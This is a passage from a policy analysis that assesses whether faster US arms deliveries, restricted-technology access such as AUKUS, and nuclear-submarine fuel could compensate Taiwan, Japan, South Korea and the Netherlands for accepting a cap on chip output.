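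Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that the United States "must keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, and the White House was still holding the package, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). China's state news agency said Trump told Xi the United States does not support Taiwan independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). The United States has long used that wording, which is weaker than the statement of opposition Xi asked for in September. The leaders plan to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in December. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that Trump will act on the package before early 2027.

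Trump can't promise the package to Taiwan in return for a chip output cap while also holding it back to get something from Beijing. This problem would be worse under the MIRI draft, because China could refuse to agree to the cap unless the United States canceled the weapons that had persuaded Taiwan to accept it.

### Four ways to speed up delivery

Releasing the hold is the simplest option, because it needs only a decision by the president. Releasing the package now would save a few months if notification would otherwise come in early 2027, and more if the hold would otherwise last for years. The weapons would still take a long time to arrive. For the December 2025 package, Taiwan took about four months after notification to issue contracts for the rocket launchers and howitzers, and eight to sign for the drones. The first of those drones could arrive within a year of notification, but the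 first howitzers are not due until 2030.

A drawdown, in which the president transfers weapons from American stocks, can save far more time because the weapons already exist. Rocket launchers due in 2032 could in principle arrive within months. Taiwan also doesn't pay for a drawdown, so it gains the full value of the weapons rather than a few extra years of use. The Biden administration announced three drawdowns for Taiwan, together worth about $1.5 billion. At least one went badly. The Cato Institute's *Taiwan Arms Backlog, September 2024 Update* (2024) covered that transfer, in which the Pentagon's inspector general found mouldy body armour and expired ammunition. The larger obstacle today is that American forces are short of the missiles Taiwan most wants. A president who cites low stocks as a reason not to notify a sale would find it hard to justify giving missiles away.

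Lending weapons is a smaller version of the same idea. In July Taiwanese media reported that the defence ministry was considering borrowing Mark 48 torpedoes from the US military. The ministry expects its own first 28 in 2027 and another 28 in 2028, so a loan might provide torpedoes only a year or so sooner. But Taiwan needs them to finish testing its home-built submarine, the Hai Kun, and European or Japanese models would not suit its systems. A few borrowed torpedoes could therefore be worth much more to Taiwan than their price.

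Moving Taiwan up the queue helps when the factory works well but has too many customers. The howitzers may be such a case, since *Liberty Times* links their late start to production capacity and the queue. If the US Army gave up some of its places, Taiwan might get its first howitzers a year or two before 2030, though this is a guess. Taiwanese officials have asked for something similar. "We have our priorities, and they have their delivery priorities," one told Axios (*Taiwan frets as U.S. withholds weapons*, 2026), adding that the two could be aligned.

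Even so, the gain would be modest. The contracts for the latest HIMARS order and the howitzers total about $6.3 billion. If the United States delivered both two years early, the extra time would be worth about $630 million to Taiwan by the service-life method, assuming 20 years of use. That is about a twentieth of the $12 billion in profit TSMC would lose in 2027 under a freeze. The offer would be worth much more if the danger of war were greatest around 2030.

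Production in Taiwan would avoid the American queue, but it would take the longest to start. In April 2026, Taiwan's defence ministry issued a contract to co-produce large-calibre ammunition, probably artillery shells, with an American partner. The contract is worth about $29 million, less than a thousandth of the backlog. New production lines would do little for weapons due before the end of the decade, but they would be useful in a long war, when China might stop ships from reaching the island. Washington could not later slow production in Taiwan as easily as it can slow a delivery from Texas or South Carolina, so it would have less leverage to make Taiwan keep to a cap.

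### The budget fight in Taipei

Faster delivery would also require Taiwan to pay sooner, and the government needs approval for the money from a legislature it does not control. In November 2025 President Lai proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion ($40 billion). In March the opposition Kuomintang proposed NT$380 billion ($12 billion) instead, enough only for the weapons notified in December. Its plan would have released money only after the ministry had a signed American offer, and would have expired in December 2028. Koo objected that many of the weapons would not arrive until years after that.

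On 8 May the legislature approved up to NT$780 billion ($25 billion) for American weapons. Of this, NT$300 billion was for the December package. The remaining NT$480 billion (about $15 billion) is roughly the price of the package that Trump is holding, which Taiwan can't yet sign for. On 29 May lawmakers released a first NT$8.81 billion, days before a payment for the rocket launchers was due.

Lai's party complained that the law left out weapons made in Taiwan, including a missile-defence system and drones. Other legislation has since restored some of that funding. The regular 2026 budget, passed in August after a record 266-day delay, included NT$63.4 billion for drones (Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact* (2026)). Later that month, lawmakers agreed to spend up to NT$240 billion on unmanned vehicles, with priority for Taiwanese models (Focus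 Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026)). The cabinet then proposed a supplementary budget of NT$607.6 billion, including NT$145.7 billion that the opposition had already rejected (Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026)).

American officials have tended to read the delays as a lack of seriousness. QOSHE's *The Real Reason Taiwan's Defense Procurement Is Stalling* (2026), reposted from *The Diplomat*, argues that doubts about American credibility make the purchases harder to sustain. Polling only partly supports this. About half of Taiwanese people believe the United States would send soldiers if China invaded, and ABC News reports that attitudes to the United States have barely changed in five years. A lawmaker could still use the hold as an argument against voting for more money. The Kuomintang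 wanted signed offers before releasing funds for weapons, and it would presumably want signed delivery dates before letting the government limit the country's largest industry.

### Whether Taipei would see a reward or a debt

Taiwan would probably think the United States already owes it the late F-16s. In September, while the first two jets were in Hawaii, Koo said Taiwan might receive extra technical support or a longer warranty because of the delay. A buyer that expects compensation for late delivery is unlikely to limit chip output in exchange for faster delivery. Taiwan has also waited for the torpedoes since 2017, and an offer to deliver them only if it accepted a cap would look like a threat.

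The stalled package is harder to classify because Taiwan has no contract for it. IANS's *Taiwan presses Trump on $14 billion arms deal* (2026) repeats a CNN statement that Taiwan has already paid, but this is doubtful because Washington can't yet formally offer the sale. Taipei still considers itself entitled to the package. Its representative in Washington, Alexander Yui, has publicly urged the administration to deliver it quickly, and the Taiwan Relations Act directs the United States to make defensive weapons available to the island. Congress also cleared the package in January without conditions on chips. If Washington later offered the weapons in exchange for limits on chip output, Lai's opponents could fairly describe the deal as a ransom.

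The package is worth most to Taiwan if Taiwan believes that Trump might never release it. An administration that wanted a cap on chip output would therefore gain leverage by maintaining that doubt, but China would see the same doubt, which would weaken the deterrence the weapons are supposed to provide.

Washington would do better to offer things that Taiwan does not already expect. Rocket launchers due in 2032 are not late, so delivering them in 2030 would go beyond what Taiwan expects. Lending it torpedoes or approving a new drawdown would do the same. These offers are smaller than the headline figure of $30 billion, and they draw on scarce American stocks and production slots that Japan also wants.

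## Delivering Japan's Tomahawk missiles faster

Japan has ordered up to 400 Tomahawks, American cruise missiles that ships and submarines fire at targets on land. Japan already has a signed contract, while Taiwan's largest arms package is held up at the White House. If Japan's missiles are late, it is because US forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks at Iran in 2026 and want replacements. Moving Japan up the delivery queue would mean taking missiles from American forces, and the loss to those forces is fairly easy to estimate.

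### The order and the reported delay

Japan wants missiles that can hit an invading force, or the bases behind it, from beyond the range of the invader's weapons. Its 2022 defence strategy made these "stand-off" missiles a priority. Japan was developing its own, but the head of its navy says in the Ministry of Defense's *海幕長定例記者会見要旨* (2026) that it bought Tomahawks because they were already in mass production and would arrive sooner. Late delivery would therefore defeat much of the purpose of the purchase.

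Japan originally planned to buy 400 missiles of the newest model, Block V, with deliveries starting in the fiscal year that began in April 2026. In October 2023 it agreed to take some older Block IV missiles so that deliveries could start a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Defense's *スタンド・オフ・ミサイルの早期整備について* (2023). Japan and the United States signed the contract in January 2024. USNI News lists 200 missiles of each model, 14 control systems, training and spare parts, at an estimated cost of $2.35 billion, for delivery between April 2025 and March 2028.

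Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi announced the first deliveries on 13 March 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Announces Start of Tomahawk Missile Deliveries to MSDF*. Two weeks later the destroyer Chokai, which had spent the winter in the United States for modifications and crew training, was ready to launch them. It fired one over the Pacific on 29 July, a test that Koizumi called "highly significant" in the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Friday, July 31, 2026*.

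By then two news organisations had reported problems with delivering the rest of the order. Bloomberg, in a story the South China Morning Post carried as *US delays Japan's Tomahawk missile supplies as Iran strikes take priority*, reported that Washington had told Tokyo to expect disruption, though it was unclear whether the United States would miss the final deadline of March 2028. Jiji Press' *U.S. Informs Japan of Tomahawk Missile Delivery Delays* summarises a 23 May *Financial Times* report that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had warned Koizumi by telephone that deliveries could be delayed by up to two years.

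Koizumi denied it three days later. Jiji Press' *Japan's Koizumi Denies Delays in Delivery of U.S. Missiles* quotes him as saying "No such talks took place" and reports his assurance that Japan would receive the missiles on schedule. He conceded that defence deliveries are sometimes late. The two-year figure deserves some caution because it comes from one anonymous person. Some delay is easier to believe, since Bloomberg had its own sources and American stocks are low. Koizumi also had a motive to deny a delay, because his ministry presents the Tomahawks as evidence that its defence build-up is working.

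The official position has not changed since. In August, Japan's Ministry of Defense listed the Tomahawk purchase among its achievements in *現行の国家防衛戦略・防衛力整備計画の評価* (2026). Koizumi met Hegseth again on 28 October, and the account in *(Update) Japan Tells U.S. of Plans to Boost Denial Defense Capabilities* (2026) covers air-to-air missiles, training and cyberattacks but not Tomahawks. Officially, the last missile is still due by March 2028. The ministry's announcements in March and July did not give the number delivered, so it is hard to tell whether the order is on pace.

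### Why new missiles take until 2030

The United States had been buying few Tomahawks, an average of 86 a year over about a decade, according to Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The manufacturer, RTX, had no reason to build more than the navy ordered, and its recent output has been below 200 a year, including foreign orders. Bloomberg puts 2025 output at about 100 new missiles. RTX also upgraded about 240 older ones that year, but upgrades don't increase the total.

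CSIS estimated the prewar stock at about 3,100 Tomahawks, so the 39 days of strikes that began on 28 February used roughly a third of it. Bloomberg puts the prewar stock at about 4,000, which includes older models and anti-ship versions.

The US Navy requested 785 Tomahawks for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Even if Congress provides the money promptly, the Pentagon needs several months to negotiate a contract. RTX then takes 34 months to deliver the first missile and up to a year to deliver the rest. If the contract is signed in about May 2027, the first missile would arrive in March 2030, when Park expects deliveries to begin. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* explains that manufacturing used to take about 24 months but now takes 36 or more for many missiles because orders exceed what the factories can produce.

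The reported two-year delay fits this timetable. It would move Japan's deadline from March 2028 to March 2030, the month the large American order begins to arrive. If the *Financial Times* is right, the Pentagon may have planned to keep most of the small output for itself and supply Japan once production rises.

Some missiles could arrive a little sooner. In August the Pentagon signed a $22.9 billion contract with RTX to expand Tomahawk production, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*. If missiles ordered under it also take 34 months, the first would arrive in mid-2029. But the Pentagon's agreements with manufacturers to expand production do not themselves provide funding, and much of the 2027 budget's missile funding depends on a separate spending bill that Congress may not pass.

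### What it would cost to put Japan first

If every Tomahawk sent to Japan means one fewer for US forces, whether it comes from the factory or from navy stocks, Japan's 400 would take two years of output at 200 missiles a year, slightly more than RTX has been making. At 785 a year, they would take about six months. Park also counts more than 200 missiles for Australia and 175 for the Netherlands. The table does not account for missiles the three countries have already received.

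| Buyer | Missiles ordered | Output used at 200 a year | Output used at 785 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 400 | 2 years | 6 months |
| Australia | 200 or more | 1 year | 3 months |
| Netherlands | 175 | 10 to 11 months | Under 3 months |
| All three | 775 or more | Nearly 4 years | 1 year |

Park expects the United States to have replaced the Tomahawks it fired at Iran by late 2030. Filling Japan's order first would delay that by only about six months, to around the middle of 2031, because missiles would by then be arriving quickly enough to close the gap. Until March 2030, though, US forces could have 400 fewer Tomahawks. Their stock at the start of 2030 would be no larger than it would have been at the start of 2028 if Japan's order had not come first.

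Keeping to the original schedule may already require something close to this. Half of Japan's order is for the older Block IV, which presumably will come from existing American stocks, so RTX would need to build only the other 200. If RTX builds 200 missiles a year, it will make about 270 between now and March 2028, and Japan would need three-quarters of them. If it builds only 100 new missiles a year, which is Bloomberg's figure, it could not finish Japan's order in time even if US forces took none.

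Park warns of a "window of vulnerability" in which the United States would have too few missiles for a war in the western Pacific. Japan worries about the same war, and if both governments thought it most likely around 2028, Japan would most want the missiles in the years when the Pentagon would be least willing to part with them. Anything that makes early delivery more valuable to Japan therefore tends to make it riskier for the United States.

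Japan and the United States might fight a war with China together, so a Tomahawk on a Japanese destroyer could still help the American side. That is a good reason to favour Japan over buyers elsewhere, but it is weakened by Koizumi's statement that Japan would use the missiles only if it came under armed attack itself. If China attacked Taiwan and left Japan alone, Japan might not fire them, so American commanders planning to defend Taiwan would probably count them as only partly available.

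Australia and the Netherlands would also notice if Japan moved ahead of them in the delivery queue. This would be awkward with the Netherlands because Washington would need its consent to a chip output cap too. Putting Japan and the Netherlands first would take 575 missiles, or nearly three years of output at 200 a year, so much faster delivery to both before 2030 would have to come from American stocks.

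### What early delivery is worth to Japan

CSIS assumes that missiles last about 20 years in storage. Under the service-life method, delivering a $2.35 billion order two years early is therefore worth about $235 million to Japan. That is less than a quarter of the $1 billion in profit that Tokyo Electron alone would lose in 2027 if a cap froze output. The true value of early delivery is lower, because the order's price includes training and control systems and some of the missiles have already arrived.

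Japan also needs ships that can fire the missiles. USNI News reports plans to fit them to eight existing destroyers and two new ships due in 2027 and 2028. Modifications and training for the destroyer Chokai took more than five months. At that pace, converting the other seven destroyers one at a time would take about three years. CSIS estimates that American destroyers and cruisers typically carry between 10 and 61 Tomahawks each, so a single Japanese destroyer could carry only a fraction of the order. Spare missiles would still be useful in a long war, but many of those that arrived early might stay in storage until a ship could carry them.

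Like Taiwan with its late F-16s, Japan would probably see on-time delivery as something the United States already owes it. Koizumi, who said there was no delay, would also have to explain why Japan had made a concession to end one. Delivering the missiles ahead of the contract schedule would avoid both problems, but that is the hardest option for Washington to arrange.

### Patriot and THAAD

The shortage also affects the interceptors that allies want for missile defence. The ground-launched Patriot is the most widely used, and all four chip-producing allies operate it. The United States had fewer than 840 of the latest Patriot interceptors left on 27 July, according to a CSIS estimate in Axios' *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (2026). Lockheed Martin makes 600 to 650 a year, and about half go to foreign buyers.

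*America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* (John 2026) cites a CSIS estimate that those buyers were already waiting for about 1,600 interceptors before the war. Filling those orders with half of current output would take about five years, and several countries have since ordered more to replace what they fired at Iranian missiles. The US Army has requested 3,203 interceptors for fiscal 2027, which would start to arrive in May 2029. Over 90 percent of the Patriot purchases for fiscal 2027 depend on the uncertain spending bill.

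THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, is scarcer. Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that 234 to 278 interceptors remain, and Lockheed makes only 96 a year. Earlier Pentagon budgets showed no deliveries to US forces between August 2023 and April 2027, but the latest one shows interceptors arriving in 2026. Park infers that the Pentagon moved its own orders ahead of foreign ones. Saudi Arabia's 2017 order for 360 interceptors is still incomplete, and the United Arab Emirates ordered 96 in 2022.

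If Park is right, allies have a recent example of the United States changing the delivery queue in its own favour during a war. If that happened again, an ally that had accepted lower chip output for an earlier place in the queue would lose its benefit, probably when it most wanted the weapons. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that its forces were using up interceptors in combat, partly to defend the Gulf states whose orders it delayed, but allies would find such delays just as hard to plan around.

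South Korea has a particular reason to be wary. The US Army keeps a THAAD battery there, which South Korea does not own, and CSIS reports that the United States may have moved parts of it to the Middle East in March. Washington could offer to return any missing parts or keep the battery fully stocked, but South Koreans would probably see this as restoring protection they already had. More Patriot interceptors would be a real gain. But at roughly $4 million to $5 million each, 300 interceptors would cost at most $1.5 billion. Getting them two years early would be worth about $150 million, while a freeze would cost an estimated $34 billion in lost profit in 2027.

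The Netherlands has also ordered 120 JASSMs, long-range missiles carried by aircraft, which would be much easier to deliver early than its Tomahawks. The US Air Force has bought nearly 500 a year for a decade, the factory is already running at full speed, and Park expects American stocks to recover within about a year. Putting the Dutch order first would use only about three months of output. But at $2.6 million each, the whole order is worth about $310 million, and having the missiles two years earlier would be worth about $31 million. ASML would lose about a hundred times that under the mildest cap. An American negotiator could offer early delivery as a gesture of goodwill but should not expect much in return.

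### Ways around the queue

More production would let Washington help an ally without taking missiles from anyone else. RTX aims to make more than 1,000 Tomahawks a year, and at that rate Japan's order would use less than five months of output. Lockheed plans to reach 2,000 Patriot interceptors a year by 2030 and to raise THAAD production to 400. As Park puts it, "the problem today isn't money; it's time". Organisation may be a problem too. John reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found in November that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production to what its forces need.

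However, expanding missile production is a weak inducement because the United States is already doing it for its own forces. Japan will benefit from faster production whether or not it accepts a cap on chip output, and an earlier place in the queue will be worth less once the queue is short.

Production in Japan could help supply other missiles. The two countries have agreed to assemble AMRAAMs, air-to-air missiles that Koizumi calls "essential for the F-35", at a new Japanese facility, according to ABC News' *US and Japan agree to establish missile-production facility* (2026). They are also considering making more Patriot interceptors in Japan and quadrupling production of the SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-launched interceptor, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Wednesday, May 20, 2026* (2026). None of these plans includes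 the Tomahawk, which RTX makes only in the United States. A Japanese Tomahawk line would take years to set up and might open just as the American shortage was ending.

Lending missiles from American stocks would be much faster. A loan of 200 would fill the gap if RTX could not build Japan's Block Vs on time, and Japan could repay it from its own later deliveries. But Japan could not return missiles it fired in a war, so the loan would then become a gift. It would also take nearly a tenth of the remaining American Tomahawks, which CSIS's figures imply number roughly 2,100. CSIS warned in November that American forces may already have to fall back on weapons with ranges under 300 miles (Fletcher, 2026, *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows*). The Pentagon might accept a loan of 50 missiles, enough to arm the next destroyer or two.

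Japan could also repeat its 2023 swap and take more of the older model in place of the newer one. That got it missiles a year sooner, though they were somewhat less capable. The swap worked because the United States had older missiles to spare, and it has fewer of them after the war.

New low-cost missiles look more promising. CSIS expects the first 1,000 ground-launched Barracuda-500Ms in 2027, about a year after the Pentagon signed its agreement with Anduril, the American company that makes them. The Pentagon wants about 10,000 missiles of this general kind by the beginning of 2030. They are smaller than Tomahawks, and the military still has to establish how well they work. But Japan has no contract for them, so an early share would be a new benefit, and Washington would be giving up part of a large supply rather than a very small one.

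### Japan's own missiles

Japan is also acquiring long-range missiles other than the Tomahawk. On 31 March 2026 it deployed its first Japanese-made stand-off missiles, including an upgraded Type 12 anti-ship missile now called the Type-25 (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Tuesday, March 31, 2026*, 2026). Janes gives the upgraded missile a range of 1,000 km, up from 200 km for the original. A Tomahawk can fly about 1,600 km. Japan is also buying the Joint Strike Missile from Norway for its F-35 fighters.

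The ministry describes the Tomahawk as a complement to these Japanese-made weapons, so a delay would hurt but would not leave Japan without long-range missiles. By fiscal 2026 it had funded eight of the eleven sets of Type-25 equipment in its current plan. Each new batch of Japanese missiles reduces what Japan would give up to receive Tomahawks sooner. When Switzerland learned that its Patriots might be late, it threatened to buy a different air-defence system. A buyer with another supplier, or its own factory, has less need to make concessions on other issues.

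These alternatives are still limited. In its August review, the ministry acknowledged that it does not yet have enough missiles for an effective deterrent and has only limited satellites and command systems for finding distant targets. The Type-25 now in service launches from the ground, while Tomahawks can be moved by ship and reach farther. Japan would therefore have good reason to want both for the next two or three years.

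American delays may be shortening that period. The ministry's review lists a change in American priorities among the ways Japan's security has worsened since 2022, and calls for a stronger domestic arms industry. If the United States held back missiles to keep its leverage, Japan would have more reason to build its own, which would reduce that leverage.

The same review calls for more and better stand-off missiles, which could mean another Tomahawk order. For Washington, these would make a better offer than the missiles it already owes, because Japan has no promised delivery date for missiles it has not ordered. Reserving 100 of them from the larger output expected after March 2030 would delay American restocking by only about six weeks. But by then Japan should have many more missiles of its own, and a chip output cap agreed in 2027 would already have cost it three years of sales.

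## Offering restricted systems and shared technology

Japan can't get its Tomahawks sooner unless a factory builds more of them or someone else waits longer. Access to a restricted system looks easier to give, because often the only barrier is policy. A president can approve a sale that earlier presidents refused, and officials can send an ally a design or a feed of targeting data without taking anything from American stocks.

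If Washington shares restricted technology and the ally leaks it, nobody can make it secret again. Washington would therefore be making a permanent concession in exchange for a cap on chip output that the ally could drop within months. It could still withhold spare parts and software updates, but the ally would keep what it had already learned from the design.

Offering a restricted system to one ally can draw objections from rivals and lead other allies to seek the same thing. When President Trump approved South Korean nuclear-powered submarines in October 2025, China's foreign ministry urged the United States and South Korea to meet their non-proliferation obligations, according to TWZ's *South Korea’s Nuclear Submarine Ambitions Take Major Step Forward* (2025). About a week later, Koizumi said Japan should discuss nuclear propulsion too, noting that Australia and South Korea were both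 going to have it.

### Submarines under AUKUS

The most generous recent grant of access is AUKUS, the pact that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Pillar 1 covers submarines, and the partners' 2023 plan for it runs to 2053, according to Dean and Nason (2025). American and British submarines are to begin rotating through Western Australia in 2027. The United States will sell Australia three to five Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s, and Australia and Britain will then build a new class together. The submarines will carry conventional weapons, but their reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Australia will receive the reactors sealed, so it never has to make or handle the fuel. Before AUKUS, the United States had shared its naval reactor technology only with Britain.

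Although the United States has agreed to supply Australia with submarines, Australia has to wait for delivery, much as Taiwan and Japan do for their weapons. American shipyards have been finishing little more than one Virginia-class submarine a year, about half the rate needed to supply both navies. Australia has agreed to pay $3 billion towards expanding the shipyards. US law also requires the president to certify before a transfer that it will not weaken the American fleet.

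In 2025 the Pentagon also began to review the whole AUKUS pact. *The AUKUS Inflection*, from CSIS, described this as a normal step for a new administration, since new governments in Australia and Britain had done the same. The review ended with Trump telling officials to go "full steam ahead" on Pillar 1, according to *Is AUKUS Pillar II a solution in need of a problem?* (2026), from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. But for about six months, Australia could not be sure of getting its submarines, even though it was already paying.

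AUKUS has also created diplomatic problems. In September 2025 the leaders of the Pacific Islands Forum adopted a declaration rejecting great-power rivalry and nuclear militarisation. 9DASHLINE's *In Forum FOIP* presents differing views on how serious the conflict with AUKUS is. Emma Salisbury of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks the island states are right to see AUKUS as militarisation near their waters, but she blames China for driving it.

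### Licence-free trade in return for new laws

Pillar 2 covers other military technology, including undersea drones, hypersonic missiles, quantum devices, AI and electronic warfare. American arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), slowed this work because companies needed a licence to send most military parts, drawings or technical advice abroad. In December 2023 Congress told the State Department to lift the requirement for Australia and Britain once the department judged their controls comparable to American ones.

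To qualify, Australia passed a law in March 2024 that made it a crime to pass controlled military technology to most foreigners inside Australia without a permit, to send on controlled goods from one foreign country to another, or to give certain military help to foreigners abroad. Offenders face up to ten years in prison. The same law removed the need for Australian permits for most trade with the other two AUKUS partners. Britain had less to change and relied largely on its National Security Act of 2023, which made it a crime to pass protected information to foreign powers. It also issued a general licence for exports to its AUKUS partners.

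The State Department declined to certify either country in April 2024 but certified both in August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September. Only governments and approved companies can use it, and many technologies are excluded and still require licences. These include naval nuclear propulsion, which the partners handle under a separate agreement, as well as many long-range missile technologies and some methods of hiding aircraft from radar. Some of the excluded technologies overlap with what Pillar 2 is supposed to develop. Australia's government still expected the exemption to cover more than 70 percent of the American defence exports to Australia that had needed an ITAR licence.

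Australia and Britain accepted new regulation to get access, and the structure of the deal could be copied. Congress set the standard in advance, officials had to certify that each ally met it, and access began only after certification.

A chip output cap would, however, cost an ally far more than these reforms cost Australia. Australia's defence department put the net benefit of the reforms at about A$600 million over ten years, so Australia expected to gain from the regulation itself. Some Australian scientists complained that the law would obstruct research with people from other countries, but no large industry had to give up sales. A freeze would cost TSMC an estimated $12 billion in profit in 2027 alone. The new laws also protected the secrets that the United States was about to share. A chip output cap would not protect a submarine design, so Congress would need a different reason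 to make access depend on a cap.

The United States bargained harder in an older case, with Canada. In 1999, the State Department cut back a similar exemption that Canada had long held, because American technology was reaching other countries through Canada. Canada set up a system for vetting companies that handle controlled goods, and the United States restored most of the exemption in 2001. The bargaining worked, but it is an example of a threat, because Canada was recovering something it already had. The regulation in this case also concerned arms exports.

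### What Pillar 2 has delivered

An invitation to join Pillar 2 would be an obvious offer to Japan or South Korea. Its value depends on what the present members have gained from it. Australian Industry Group's *Developing industry capability and partnerships for AUKUS Pillar 2* describes Pillar 2 as the half of AUKUS with the most immediate potential for Australian industry. *AUKUS Pillar 2 critical pathways* (2024), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, describes success as the three countries producing and fielding leading military technology together.

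In ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (December 2026), Bryce Barros credits the AUKUS partners with setting up important mechanisms for cooperation and experiments. But he warns that a successful experiment does not equip troops, and that Pillar 2 could generate a lot of activity without consistently producing anything they can use. He would measure Pillar 2 by the time from an agreed military need to the first fielded equipment, and by how well that equipment performs.

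Other assessments range from harsh to patient. Dean and Nason wrote in June 2025 that the partners had "little to show for it". The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused* cites a warning from Charles Edel and Abraham Denmark, who helped to establish AUKUS, that its priorities were too broad. *AUKUS Turns Five* (Edel, 2026) describes the whole pact as scaffolding that has yet to prove it can bear weight. By contrast, USSC's *Patience please AUKUS Pillar 2 is indeed making progress* argues that much of the real progress lies in preparing for later cooperation. The licensing exemption supports that view and may be Pillar 2's most useful result so far.

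Japan and South Korea have been waiting to join Pillar 2 of AUKUS since 2024. That April, the AUKUS defence ministers named Japan as a prospective partner. Lowy Institute's *AUKUS Pillar II growing too quickly* noted that Canada and New Zealand were also interested, and advised the members to achieve something before they expanded. In September 2024, the three AUKUS leaders added South Korea to the countries they were consulting. In January 2026, USSC's *Impact and effort* still referred to three participating governments, and the American review that ended around then produced little public information about Pillar 2.

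Washington would need Australia and Britain to agree before admitting either country. Membership would not include the licensing exemption, because Congress wrote it for Australia and Britain. Japan would also have to reassure American officials about its secrecy rules, since it introduced security clearances for sensitive economic information only in 2025. An exemption would be worth about $40 million a year to Japan if it gained as much as Australia expected to. Japan's arms industry is larger than Australia's and might gain several times that, but Tokyo Electron alone would lose about $1 billion in 2027 under a freeze.

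### South Korea's nuclear-powered submarines

South Korea got a far bigger promise. Before his meeting with Trump on 29 October 2025, President Lee Jae Myung said publicly that he would appreciate a decision to let his country receive fuel for nuclear-powered submarines (The Tribune's *Trump gives South Korea approval to build nuclear powered submarines*). Trump then announced on social media that he had approved the submarines. In a second post he wrote that South Korea would build its submarine in Philadelphia. TWZ points out that the shipyard he probably meant has never built one. South Korean ministers told lawmakers that their country would build the submarines and reactors itself and get the fuel from the United States.

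Two weeks later, the two governments put the approval in writing in the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting with President Lee* (2025). The United States agreed to work closely with South Korea on the project, "including avenues to source fuel". This commits the United States to help look for fuel, which is weaker than promising to supply it.

In September 2026 South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it wanted to negotiate an arrangement for using nuclear material in submarines, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA says S. Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). In November its arms procurement agency approved the basic plan for the submarines. The agency expects to sign a contract with a builder by the end of 2027, launch the first submarine in the mid-2030s and have it in service in the late 2030s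 or later. The Korea Times' *Arms review committee approves plan for nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026) cites media reports of at least three submarines costing 28.9 trillion won ($21.3 billion). They would run on uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, well below weapons grade, and the United States has consented to this.

The fuel talks have hardly begun. The two sides opened formal negotiations in early June 2026 (Park (2026), in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). They planned another round for July but had not set a date by late that month, while Washington was occupied with the Middle East, according to Prokerala's *South Korean FM urges faster progress in talks with Rubio* (2026). In November a South Korean official could cite only one vice-ministerial consultation (Bahk (2026), in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*).

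The existing nuclear agreement between the two countries covers civilian uses, so Seoul wants a separate one under the military cooperation provisions of the US Atomic Energy Act, citing AUKUS as the precedent. Eliot Kang, a former US assistant secretary of state, said in June that reaching one could take more than a year and would depend partly on who controlled Congress (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). Democrats, who tend to be more cautious about spreading nuclear technology, have since won both houses. South Korean lawmakers from both main parties plan to visit Washington after their session ends in December to win over the Democratic leaders (Song, 2026, *여야, 핵잠 열쇠 쥔 美민주당 설득 나선다*).

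Even with an agreement, making the fuel would be a problem. The United States has had little capacity to produce uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, and companies developing new civilian reactors also want it.

### Whether South Korea paid for the submarines

The document that confirmed the submarines also set out $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States, including $150 billion for shipbuilding. The timing makes it less likely that this investment was payment for the submarines. The two governments had announced the investment deal in July, three months before Trump approved the submarines. Trump said South Korea was paying the $350 billion for lower tariffs, and he attributed the submarine approval to the strength of the alliance.

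The two promises have since become linked. Ji (2026) writes in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* that neither is legally conditional on the other but that they are "intertwined in practice". The South Korean president's National Security Office has acknowledged that delays in the investment projects held up the security talks. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea-US $200 bil. investment talks hit last-stage hurdles over 'commercial viability'* that by September the investment talks were stuck too, mainly over whether the projects would be commercially viable.

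The war with Iran then added a condition that is not in the fact sheet. Trump complained in August that Seoul had refused his request for military help and warned he would "remember that" (Yi, 2026, *Iran war hinders multiple Korea-US projects*). A security researcher told Yi that under Trump, a disagreement in one area could easily affect negotiations in others.

Most likely, tariffs secured the investment, the submarines made the package easier to accept in Seoul, and Washington later found the unfinished part useful as leverage. South Korean negotiators would remember this if Washington offered them another benefit that took ten years to arrive. South Korea could limit chip output in 2027 and then have the fuel held up in 2030 by an unrelated dispute.

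In the fact sheet, the White House also listed South Korea's commitment to spend $25 billion on American military equipment by 2030 among the things South Korea would do for the alliance. Because Washington has treated these purchases as a South Korean concession, it would struggle to present further arms sales as a reward. American officials have also been pressing South Korean chipmakers to build factories in the United States, and both leaders welcomed South Korean investment in semiconductors and AI, so a cap on chip output would reverse part of the same deal.

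### What South Korea still needs

A guaranteed fuel supply is the best submarine offer Washington has left. Seoul may feel that Trump has already promised it, but the fact sheet is vague enough that a firm commitment for the life of the submarines would add to what South Korea has now. It would also give the United States lasting leverage over the deal, because reactors using this kind of fuel would probably need refueling at least once during the submarine's life. South Korea's wish to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for civilian use is a separate demand.

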